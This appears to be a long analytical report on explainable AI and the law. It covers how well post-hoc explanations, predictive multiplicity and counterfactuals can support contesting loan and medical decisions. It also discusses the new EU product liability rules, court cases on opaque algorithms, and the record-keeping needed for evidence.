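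The law professors Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen are more hostile to technical explanations. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), they argue that lawmakers want the real reasons for a decision, but post-hoc methods provide a second model's account of the model that made it, so the public gets only the appearance of the transparency it was promised. They think such accounts often can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons or support judgments about blame. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly calls the EU's rights to an explanation reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning don't match.

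This criticism is strongest against LIME and much weaker against a counterfactual that the bank has checked by running the original model. But even a true counterfactual doesn't show that the bank was entitled to refuse the applicant. Babic and Cohen would rather lawmakers consider interpretable models and openly accept any loss of accuracy. That loss seems to be small on most credit data.

BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, defends the right for a different reason. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge unfair scoring or discrimination if only companies know how their systems work. BEUC considers the right in the AI Act essential for accountability, enforcement and redress because it makes companies disclose information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

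BEUC's argument is a good answer to anyone who would drop the right to an explanation because current explanations are poor. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case got a bad explanation, but she could see from it that the agency's account didn't fit the refusal, and the law gave her a way to demand a better one. Her case also supports the critics, since few people would go through several authorities and courts, as she did, over a contract worth €10 a month. BEUC's argument shows why companies should owe people an explanation, but not that SHAP or any other method is good enough to provide it.

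Bauer and colleagues propose to spare borrowers that effort by having accredited intermediaries examine lenders' models in secure facilities. Each intermediary would give borrowers a report on the main factors in their case, realistic counterfactuals and how uncertain these are. It would also report to supervisors on the model's overall behaviour, its fairness and the stability of its explanations. The intermediary couldn't also advise the lender on designing the model, and regulators would watch any intermediary that depended on a few large clients. These precautions matter because an intermediary that depends on a bank's business has much the same reason as the bank to choose a convenient explanation.

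## What an explanation can prove about a contested decision

A refused loan applicant may claim that the decision was wrong because she would have repaid, or that it rested on a forbidden ground such as her race. If she wants compensation, she also has to prove that the decision caused her loss. An explanation of the model's output can help her prove each of these points, but it is rarely enough to establish any.

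### Ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, begin by distinguishing recourse from contestability. An applicant who seeks recourse after a bank refuses her a loan accepts that the refusal was right, and wants to change her circumstances so that the bank approves her and she repays. If she contests the refusal instead, she believes that she would have repaid the loan, and wants evidence that will make the bank reverse its decision. Advice to earn another £15,000 doesn't help her contest the decision.

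They distinguish four kinds of error, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Error | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic | People with her true figures repay often enough to meet the bank's cut-off |
| A wrong decision somewhere nearby | The model decides wrongly for someone with similar figures |
| An inaccurate score somewhere nearby | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar figures, though the decision may be right |

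To define an epistemic error, let p(x) be the true probability that someone with figures x repays, and τ the bank's cut-off. Her figures justify a loan if

p(x) > τ

But the bank has only an estimate p̂ of that probability and its own record x̃ of her figures, so it lends if p̂(x̃) > τ. An epistemic error occurs when the two tests give different results. If half of the people with her figures repay and the cut-off is 60%, the refusal is justified on her data even if she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues think only the top two errors justify a reversal, because most models make mistakes somewhere.

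### Why a strange explanation proves so little

A decision tree trained on data about 1,000 German borrowers refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight, meaning that a larger request counted toward approval. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so something is wrong with the tree. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right.

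A simple example from the same paper illustrates this. One number x, between 0 and 1, describes each applicant and is also her true chance of repaying. The bank's cut-off is a 0.5 chance of repayment, so it should approve everyone with x above 0.5. Its model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves everyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

- **Counterfactual.** The model refuses an applicant at 0.20 but would approve her at 0.26. Two nearly identical people get different decisions, but her refusal is right and the approval at 0.26 is wrong.
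- **LIME.** Near an applicant at 0.60, LIME finds that the score falls as x rises, although a higher x means a safer borrower. The scores are inaccurate, yet the model approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, as it should.
- **Anchor.** For an applicant at 0.55, the anchor is "approve everyone between 0.25 and 0.75". This conflicts with the correct rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan, but her own approval is right.

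Freiesleben and colleagues prove general versions of these results, even assuming that the person's intuition about lending is correct. Under that assumption, counterfactuals and anchors can establish that the model decides some nearby case wrongly, while LIME can establish only that a score is inaccurate, and only if its formula fits the model well enough.

The result for anchors could be stronger. Suppose everyone with large savings really should get a loan, and the bank refuses an applicant who has large savings. The refusal is wrong, but the rule and the refusal are enough to prove that without the anchor. This didn't arise for the applicant at 0.55, who was outside the rule.

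The German example is also extreme. The tree was right about 68% of test cases, but 70% of the borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The researchers also picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. A better model should produce fewer oddities, but an oddity would still not show which decision was wrong.

### When equally good models disagree

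Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong input data and neglected facts.

If the bank trains its model again with a different random seed or slightly different settings, it may get a model that is just as accurate but decides some cases differently. This is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 40 approve the applicant and 60 refuse her. Her figures justify only one decision. If they justify approval, 60 models are wrong, and if they justify refusal, 40 are wrong. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40% chance of deciding her case wrongly. In general,

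P(wrong decision) ≥ the smaller of P(approve) and P(refuse)

This assumes that the bank has her figures right, that its model came from the same process as the others, and that the bank has no good reason to think its model is better. It also takes the bank's aims as given. A "wrong" decision here is one that is wrong by the bank's own test of who is likely enough to repay, so the applicant can't use the result to argue that the test is too strict.

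The theorem is about a model that the bank has yet to draw, so the 40% is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is the justified decision, all 60 models that refuse her are right, including the one the bank used. The split shows that the bank's procedure was unreliable in her case, which is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan.

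The scores behind the split matter too. If all 100 models score her between 0.55 and 0.65, she is a borderline case under every model. If the scores range from 0.2 to 0.9, the bank has learned very little about people like her.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) call the share of models that disagree with the majority the conflict ratio. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and here it is 0.4. They recommend that organisations involve a person whenever the ratio is high. To calculate it, the bank would train models with different settings and on resampled versions of its data, then keep the accurate ones. Varying only the settings isn't enough. In a test where a coin toss decided the right answer for half of the cases, models trained on identical data agreed far too often.

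The calculation can require fairly little computing. On data about American defendants scored by COMPAS, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, and an exhaustive search that produced over two million trees raised this only to 52%. These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a person is counted even if only one tree's prediction differs from the rest. In experiments on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues also included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. A bank could reasonably object that such models aren't equally good.

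A conflict ratio of zero is weak evidence that a decision was sound, because a wider search or another type of model might reveal a conflict. The bank could also avoid finding conflicts by training only similar models. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the bank to sample at random from all plausible, accurate models, without regard to the person's figures.

### Wrong data and neglected facts

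Errors in the data give the applicant a more direct argument. Suppose the bank recorded debts of £20,000, but she owes £2,000, and the model gives her 0.7 on the correct figures. The refusal was then a mistake by the bank's own standard. This assumes that the model is right, but the bank can hardly deny that while relying on it. To make the argument, she needs to see the figures the bank used and have the model run on other figures, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

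She may also have relevant facts that were not in the model's input. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history of the essay. The loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, but the bank's form has no box for it. The refusal could then be unjustified given all the evidence, even if the bank's data supported it.

In support, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that, if the probabilities are right, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, this is true only for a cut-off of one half. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.6, and 200 applicants have identical files. If 122 of them would repay, the bank approves them all and makes 78 mistakes. An extra fact then divides them into two groups of 100, in which 59 and 63 people would repay. The bank now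 refuses the first group and makes 96 mistakes, because it refuses 59 people who would repay and approves 37 who would not.

The bank is still better off by its own standard. A cut-off of 0.6 implies that a bad loan costs one and a half times as much as turning away a good borrower, and the bank avoided 41 bad loans but turned away 59 good borrowers. So the principle holds for the total cost of the mistakes, though not for their number.

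In practice, the bank has no model that includes her job contract. Someone must judge how much the contract matters, and she will usually have to make the case herself.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. That is plausible for wrong data and neglected facts, since the regulation lets people correct their data and state their view. It is less plausible for the decisions of a hundred rival models. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the bank wants to correct its mistakes. If it doesn't, they leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate.

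### What counterfactuals can still contribute

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review of a decision from information that is enough to overturn it, and adopt the first, lower standard. The German applicant has a good case by that standard. If asking for more money never makes someone a safer borrower, the bank can't defend both its refusal at 1,344 and its approval at 1,382, so it should at least review the decision. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from their different standards.

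A counterfactual can also lead someone to a neglected fact. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and it wouldn't have if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual suggests that his diagnosis is relevant, though he would need some medical knowledge to see why.

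Huang and Grote accept that counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data, because the counterfactual an applicant receives may not involve the figure that is incorrect. Showing her the bank's records would be simpler.

The main obstacle is still the bank's freedom to choose among many true counterfactuals. Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. This is close to what-if access. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited queries could copy the model or infer private information from it. Case workers would make the process expensive, and Huang and Grote don't try to determine how much expense is acceptable.

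### Proving a forbidden ground

The clearest evidence of discrimination would be a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". Huang and Grote argue that such a counterfactual can be enough to justify demanding that an employer revoke a rejection, even if race wasn't the main reason for it and a smaller change would also have led to an interview. An employer therefore couldn't answer the complaint by showing that SHAP ranked race tenth in importance.

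Finding such a counterfactual may take more than one test. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five protected traits, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of changes to test, even if each trait has only one alternative.

Testing can also fail when a lawful reason and an unlawful one are each sufficient for the decision. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a model denies Alice a loan, and either her gender or her credit score would have been enough. Changing only one of them still leads to a denial, so neither passes the usual test of whether the result would have been different without it. An auditor could expose the gender rule by running the model on women with good credit, whom it would also refuse.

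More often, the forbidden trait isn't an input. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, did not get low-skilled service jobs because of his personality test results, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. Huang and Grote point out that his case needed a true counterfactual, that he would have been offered an interview if his test result had been better. It also needed evidence from outside the model that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work.

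### Why attribution cannot clear a model

An input that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy. Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. In group A, 80% live in the south of a city, and in group B, 80% live in the north. The bank's model uses only the district and gives everyone in the south a score of 0.8 and everyone in the north a score of 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.6, the bank approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

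Now take a member of group B who lives in the north. The average score is 0.60 overall, 0.48 in group B and 0.40 in the north. Two versions of SHAP explain her score as follows:

| How SHAP fills in missing inputs | Group | District |
|---|---|---|
| As if they were unrelated to the others | 0 | −0.20 |
| Taking the relations between them into account | −0.06 | −0.14 |

In the second row, group membership subtracts 0.12 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is the average, −0.06. The bank could truthfully report the zero, although its model refuses group B four times as often as group A. *Null importance* (2026) stresses that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on how the method scores partial information. The −0.06 doesn't prove that the model uses group membership, because group membership isn't one of its inputs.

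To show that district is a proxy, the applicant has to establish that district reveals group membership and that the model uses district. The first row of the table helps only to establish that the model uses district. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that several inputs together can also form a proxy. Suppose every woman gives the same answer to two yes-or-no questions, every man answers yes to one and no to the other, and half of each sex answers yes to each question. Neither answer alone gives any information about sex, but the two together determine it.

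Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, compared post-hoc explanations with what European discrimination law requires. El-Sharif (2022) explains in his summary of the article that both direct and indirect discrimination involve treating a protected group less favourably than another group. The criterion refers to the forbidden ground in direct discrimination but looks neutral in indirect discrimination. Post-hoc explanations aren't designed to compare outcomes between groups, and they can be unstable or unfaithful to the model. Vale and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't reliably show the absence of discrimination, though they are useful when developers design a model.

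*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) is more optimistic and proposes formal explanations meant to expose unjustified proxies in a single decision. Any such method needs separate information about how the inputs relate to protected groups, because a model like the bank's doesn't contain it.

### What group comparisons add

The direct way to find the disparity is to compare approval rates. Lenders often do this with an adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the other's. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, and here it is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Calculating it requires data on each applicant's group but no explanation of the model.

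The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that an American claim of disparate impact, roughly equivalent to indirect discrimination, starts from unequal outcomes, whatever their cause. Further argument must establish that a correlated input caused them and that business necessity doesn't excuse its use. Explanations are more useful at this stage. If attributions point to district, an expert can train a model without it and see whether the gap shrinks and how much accuracy falls.

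Predictive multiplicity also helps in challenging the bank's model. If the bank could have used an equally accurate model with a much smaller gap, it will struggle to argue that it needed the one it chose. Deleting the protected trait may not produce such a model. In an example from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, training a model without race removed race's effect but gave weight to a related input, whether an institution was public or private.

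A disparity between groups also doesn't prove that a particular person suffered from it. If the bank's model used income as well as district, it might have refused some applicants from the north even if they had lived elsewhere. Conversely, Huang and Grote note that a model can produce similar results for two groups and still discriminate against an individual. A claimant may therefore need the comparison between groups to show a pattern and a counterfactual to show that it affected her.

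### From the score to the injury

Suppose a hospital's model rates a man's risk of sepsis as low, a doctor sends him home, and he later loses a leg. SHAP reports that his normal temperature lowered the score by 0.3. To show that the model's output cost him his leg, he would have to establish that:

1. the low score was an error that a sound model or correct data would have avoided
2. the doctor would have treated him if the score had been high
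3. treatment at that point would have saved the leg

The 0.3 doesn't establish any of these, because it only describes how the model's score for him compares with its scores for other patients. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods don't even measure how the score would respond if someone changed an input, unless further assumptions hold.

The explanation could still help to find the cause of the error. If the man had taken paracetamol before he arrived, the weight on temperature would suggest that the drug had lowered his score by masking his fever. If a nurse had mistyped the temperature, running the model on the correct reading would show whether the mistake had kept the score low.

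Showing whether the doctor would have acted differently requires evidence about her, such as hospital records, which may show whether she saw the score and how she used it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have little evidence on whether disagreement between models carries over into people's decisions. Its college admissions experiment randomly assigns which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees. A hospital could use the same design to measure how much scores affect its doctors on average, but not to determine what one doctor would have done on a particular night.

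The uncertainties multiply. If there is an 80% chance that a high score would have led to treatment, and a 50% chance that treatment would have saved the leg, a correct score would have saved it with a probability of

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

This figure holds even if everyone agrees that the score was wrong. A more faithful explanation of the model wouldn't change it, but better medical evidence might.

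When software decides alone, the claimant can skip the question about the doctor, because a score below the cut-off automatically leads to a refusal. The loan applicant would still have to prove her loss. If another bank offered her the same loan the next day, she lost very little, however bad the first bank's model was.

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) likewise treats the link between a defect or fault and physical damage as something claimants must establish. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) concludes that explanations are unlikely to settle such questions, because they seldom show that an algorithm caused a specific harm. Expert witnesses could still use them to describe how a system works in general, or to help a court judge whether its developers took reasonable precautions. Even that is difficult while developers have no accepted standard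 for using explanations. A developer who never used any could reply that the methods are too unreliable to have made a difference.

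## How courts and liability rules deal with AI that cannot be explained

The man who lost his leg after a hospital's model underrated his risk of sepsis has to prove what went wrong, which may be impossible if nobody can explain the model. Liability law can help him in two main ways. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, or presume the fact he can't prove and leave the company to disprove it. New EU rules on product liability, which apply from 9 December 2026, provide for both.

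### Negligence and defective products

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the developer, hospital or doctor owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused his injury. People are usually liable in negligence only for kinds of harm they could have foreseen, and Lior (2024), in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, notes that opacity makes a system's behaviour harder to foresee.

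The patient can avoid part of the problem by examining what the developer did rather than how the model works. If the developer never tested the model on patients who had taken paracetamol, or ignored complaints from other hospitals, emails and test reports may prove it. He would still have to show that proper testing would have led to a model that detected his condition.

In a product liability claim, it usually doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. But a model that detects 90% of sepsis cases misses one in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. American courts disagree about whether software is a product at all, and they often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The patient might point to a readable model that would have raised the alarm in his case.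 If the two models are equally accurate, though, the readable one would have made mistakes about other patients, so it isn't obviously safer.

### What the EU directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product. It counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that built its own sepsis model could be liable for it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, the court must take into account any failure to do so. The directive's introductory recitals, as published by the Council of the EU, give the example of a smoke alarm. A sepsis warning system is similar, though the court would still have to decide how many cases the public is entitled to expect it to catch.

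Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, he can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The manufacturer must disclose only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

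According to the recitals, the manufacturer may have to create documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A table of the model's misses by age group would fit that description. SHAP values may not, because computing them requires a new analysis of the model. The patient would probably do better to ask for supervised access to the model.

He still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of this if he can show certain other facts:

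| The court presumes | If the claimant shows that |
|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use |
| Causation | The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage |
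| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what he is trying to prove is likely |

The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult matters most for black-box AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and they say that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how those characteristics make causation harder to prove. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", which the directive doesn't define. The recitals indicate only that this standard is lower than the usual national standard of proof, which often requires a high degree of probability.

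On the earlier figures, a correct score would have had a 40% chance of saving his leg. A court that takes "likely" to mean more than 50% would not presume causation. He has a better chance if he can prove the defect, because the court must then presume causation if missed sepsis typically leads to injuries like his. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption with the same 40%, and the directive doesn't specify how strong a rebuttal has to be. But the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the doctor.

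A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. A manufacturer might argue that no fault in a black-box system could have been discovered, but the defence should fail if comparing error rates between groups of patients would have exposed the fault. A post-hoc explanation of other cases could also help defeat the defence if it would have led engineers to the fault, even if no explanation of the patient's own score would help him.

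### Losses outside the directive

The woman whom the bank refused can't use the directive because she lives in Britain, where it doesn't apply. A borrower in France couldn't use it to challenge a refused loan either. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. People who lose loans or jobs therefore have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection, equality and negligence.

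The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under it, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

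Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn proposal back. In a debate in October 2026, Socialists called the withdrawal a mistake, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a law that would also cover harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. That is a weak answer for people who want compensation, because the Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't create a right to damages.

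### When the new rules start

The directive covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. But if an AI system changes substantially, through a manufacturer's update or its own continued learning, then under the recitals the system counts as newly supplied on the date of the change. An old model may therefore come under the new rules after retraining.

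Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five that had made no publicly known progress, including Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country is late, people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

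National laws may also differ on how difficult it must be to prove a claim before a court steps in. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this, since it generally bars countries from adopting stricter or looser rules.

### Whether a fair trial needs an explanation

Presumptions let a court decide who pays without anyone learning why the model failed. Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that this isn't enough. The paper, which predates the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, holds that both EU proposals mainly helped people find out whether a company had complied with standards such as those in the AI Act. But a person harmed by an AI system wants to know how it works and why it produced the harmful output. Grozdanovski argues that the parties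 need post-hoc explanations as well as documents to take part in the trial on equal terms and answer each other's evidence.

The criticism fits some of the presumptions better than others. A manufacturer can follow every rule and still sell a model that misses patients who have taken paracetamol, and its compliance files might never show this. But the presumption for excessively difficult cases doesn't require the manufacturer to have broken a rule. Grozdanovski's argument about defendants' rights is stronger, because a company that doesn't know why its model failed may struggle to rebut a presumption against it.

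Lior takes the opposite view, that existing tort law is flexible enough to handle AI even when its decisions can't be explained. Courts have long dealt with products that neither side fully understands. If a glass bottle explodes in someone's hand during normal use, the directive doesn't require the victim to explain the flaw in the glass. Strict liability can work the same way when an AI system obviously malfunctions, but a wrongly low score isn't an obvious malfunction.

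Rerunning the model on corrected data can often supply the missing evidence. Suppose a system raises an alarm at 0.5 and scored a patient at 0.35. His chart shows a temperature of 38.6°C, but a nurse entered it into the system as 36.8°C. If the score with the correct temperature is 0.7, the system would have raised an alarm, and his best claim is against the hospital for the typing error. If the score is still below 0.5, the system would have raised no alarm despite his fever, which supports a claim against the manufacturer. SHAP values for the original score couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

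To prove a defect, he would need to find out whether the model misses similar patients. An explanation could suggest which patients to look at, and tests on their records could confirm the pattern. Grozdanovski is therefore right that compliance documents don't give the parties enough, but access to the model would give them most of what they need. An explanation produced by the manufacturer alone might make the trial less fair, since the manufacturer could choose one that suited it.

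Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell combine the two approaches in their 2022 conference paper, *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*. According to Dela Cruz (2022), in *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022*, they look for both legal and technical ways around opacity, so that people who develop or buy AI are held responsible for failing to take care. In an article on driverless cars, Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022) warn that the work requires deep technical expertise and will probably be expensive. An injured person with a small claim may not be able to afford it, whereas a presumption costs much less to use.

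### What courts have done

American courts have mostly faced this problem when public bodies used secret software. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard an appeal from Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS risk scores. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge their accuracy because the developer kept the scoring method secret. The court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the answers and public records behind the scores, and partly because the judge had other reasons for it. It also ruled that the scores must not determine a sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about their limits.

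Checking the inputs would have helped Loomis find a mistyped answer, but not a fault in the calculation. A federal court in Texas took the risk of faulty calculations more seriously in 2017. Houston's school district used secret software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a poor rating. The teachers' expert testified that nobody could check the ratings without the vendor's equations and source code. The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over ratings they couldn't verify.

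The judge didn't think the vendor had to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body can't use secret software fairly, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. The case also showed that re-running a system isn't always simple. The district had said that correcting one teacher's rating would mean repeating the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's rating.

In 2021, a New Jersey appeal court ordered that experts for Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, should get access to the source code of the DNA software used against him, under conditions that protected the vendor's secrets. Pickett's claim rested on the constitutional duty of public bodies to follow fair procedures, so a similar claim would be of limited use against a private bank.

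Expert analysis of an algorithm's general behaviour can succeed as evidence in an ordinary commercial case. In 2020, Australia's Federal Court found that the hotel comparison site Trivago had misled its users about its most prominent offers. After hearing experts on the ranking algorithm, the court found that the fees booking sites paid had strongly influenced which offer the algorithm put at the top. In about two thirds of listings, a cheaper offer than the top one was available. The regulator had to prove a pattern, which is easier than proving why an algorithm made one particular decision.

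Sometimes the output itself is unlawful, so a court doesn't need to know how the model produced it. In one case, a summary that Google's AI wrote above its search results falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*). On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich treated the summary as Google's own content and held the company directly liable for it (LG München I, 2026).

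A Munich court said Google could have compared its AI summary with the sources but failed to do so even after the publisher's lawyers complained, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court granted an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports. Courts could take the same approach to a language model that writes a false statement about a loan applicant, but not to a low sepsis score, because nobody can check the score against a source.

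### An explanation as expert evidence

If an expert offers a SHAP analysis in an American federal court, the judge must decide whether it is reliable enough to admit. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the expert must have enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court said judges can consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Some state courts rely mainly on general acceptance.

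SHAP would do well on some of these questions because it is widely used and researchers have reviewed and tested it extensively. Its error rate depends on what the expert uses it to prove. If she testifies that income accounts for −0.14 of the difference between an applicant's score and the average, she may be exactly right about a simple model. But if she infers that the applicant would have scored higher with a slightly larger income, Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest she might do no better than guessing.

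General acceptance is also hard to show, because data scientists haven't agreed on when SHAP gives the right answer. Even if the other side's expert uses a different comparison group and reaches the opposite conclusion, a judge might admit both analyses and let the jury weigh them.

A counterfactual should face fewer objections if it has been tested. The expert runs a preserved copy of the model with one input changed, and the opposing expert can repeat the run. This establishes what the model would have done, as long as the copy is authentic and the model's output doesn't depend on chance. An expert who concluded from the score that the model caused the injury, without evidence about the doctor and the treatment, would have trouble showing that she had applied her method reliably.

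Machine output can also reach a court without an expert witness, for example if a bank manager presents a chart. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence, except for the output of basic scientific instruments, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, many of them critical. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the phrase "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include any computer printout.

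Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal rules sent proposed Rule 707 back for revision and further study. The advisory committee on evidence planned to meet with technical experts on 15 October, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The delay makes little difference to an expert who presents a SHAP analysis herself, because Rule 702 already covers her testimony.

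### Records that would let someone check

All these kinds of evidence depend on records, and the organisation that owes the explanation often doesn't have them. A hospital may have bought its model from one company and its patient database from another. The hospital knows what the doctor saw, but only the manufacturer can say how the model changed in last month's update. Under the directive, the patient can ask for evidence the defendant has. The recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the manufacturer may not get the hospital's logs.

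Logs can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Once the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An injured person has three years to sue, starting when he knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who is liable, but generally can't sue more than ten years after the product came onto the market. If a patient first suspects that an AI model contributed to his injury a year after his operation, the logs of his case may be gone. A court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function required by law, but this presumption doesn't help the patient if the product kept logs and the hospital deleted them.

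These records would do the most to help a court:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The exact inputs and when staff entered them | Whether wrong data led to the score |
| The model version, its settings and the code that prepares the data | What the model would have done with other inputs |
| The score, the cut-off and any alert | What the system recommended |
| What the doctor or bank clerk saw and did | Whether the output affected the decision |
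| Test results and complaints, broken down by group | Whether the fault was part of a pattern, and whether the company knew |

Keeping old models is usually cheap for a lender. A bank that updates its model every week will have about 520 versions after ten years, and at 10 megabytes each they would fit on an ordinary 8-gigabyte memory stick. The inputs need more care because data protection law limits how long a bank may keep personal information, so the bank would need to justify the period it chooses. Snoswell and colleagues want regulators to require adequate documentation from AI companies now, and Reed Smith advises businesses to locate their design, testing and update records before a court asks for them.

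A decision is harder to re-test when the bank made it with a language model rented from another company. The bank can save the full prompt and the reply, but the same prompt may produce a different reply next time, so an expert would have to run the prompt many times and report how often the reply is a refusal. If the provider has withdrawn that version of the model, nobody can run the test unless the bank's contract required the provider to keep a copy.
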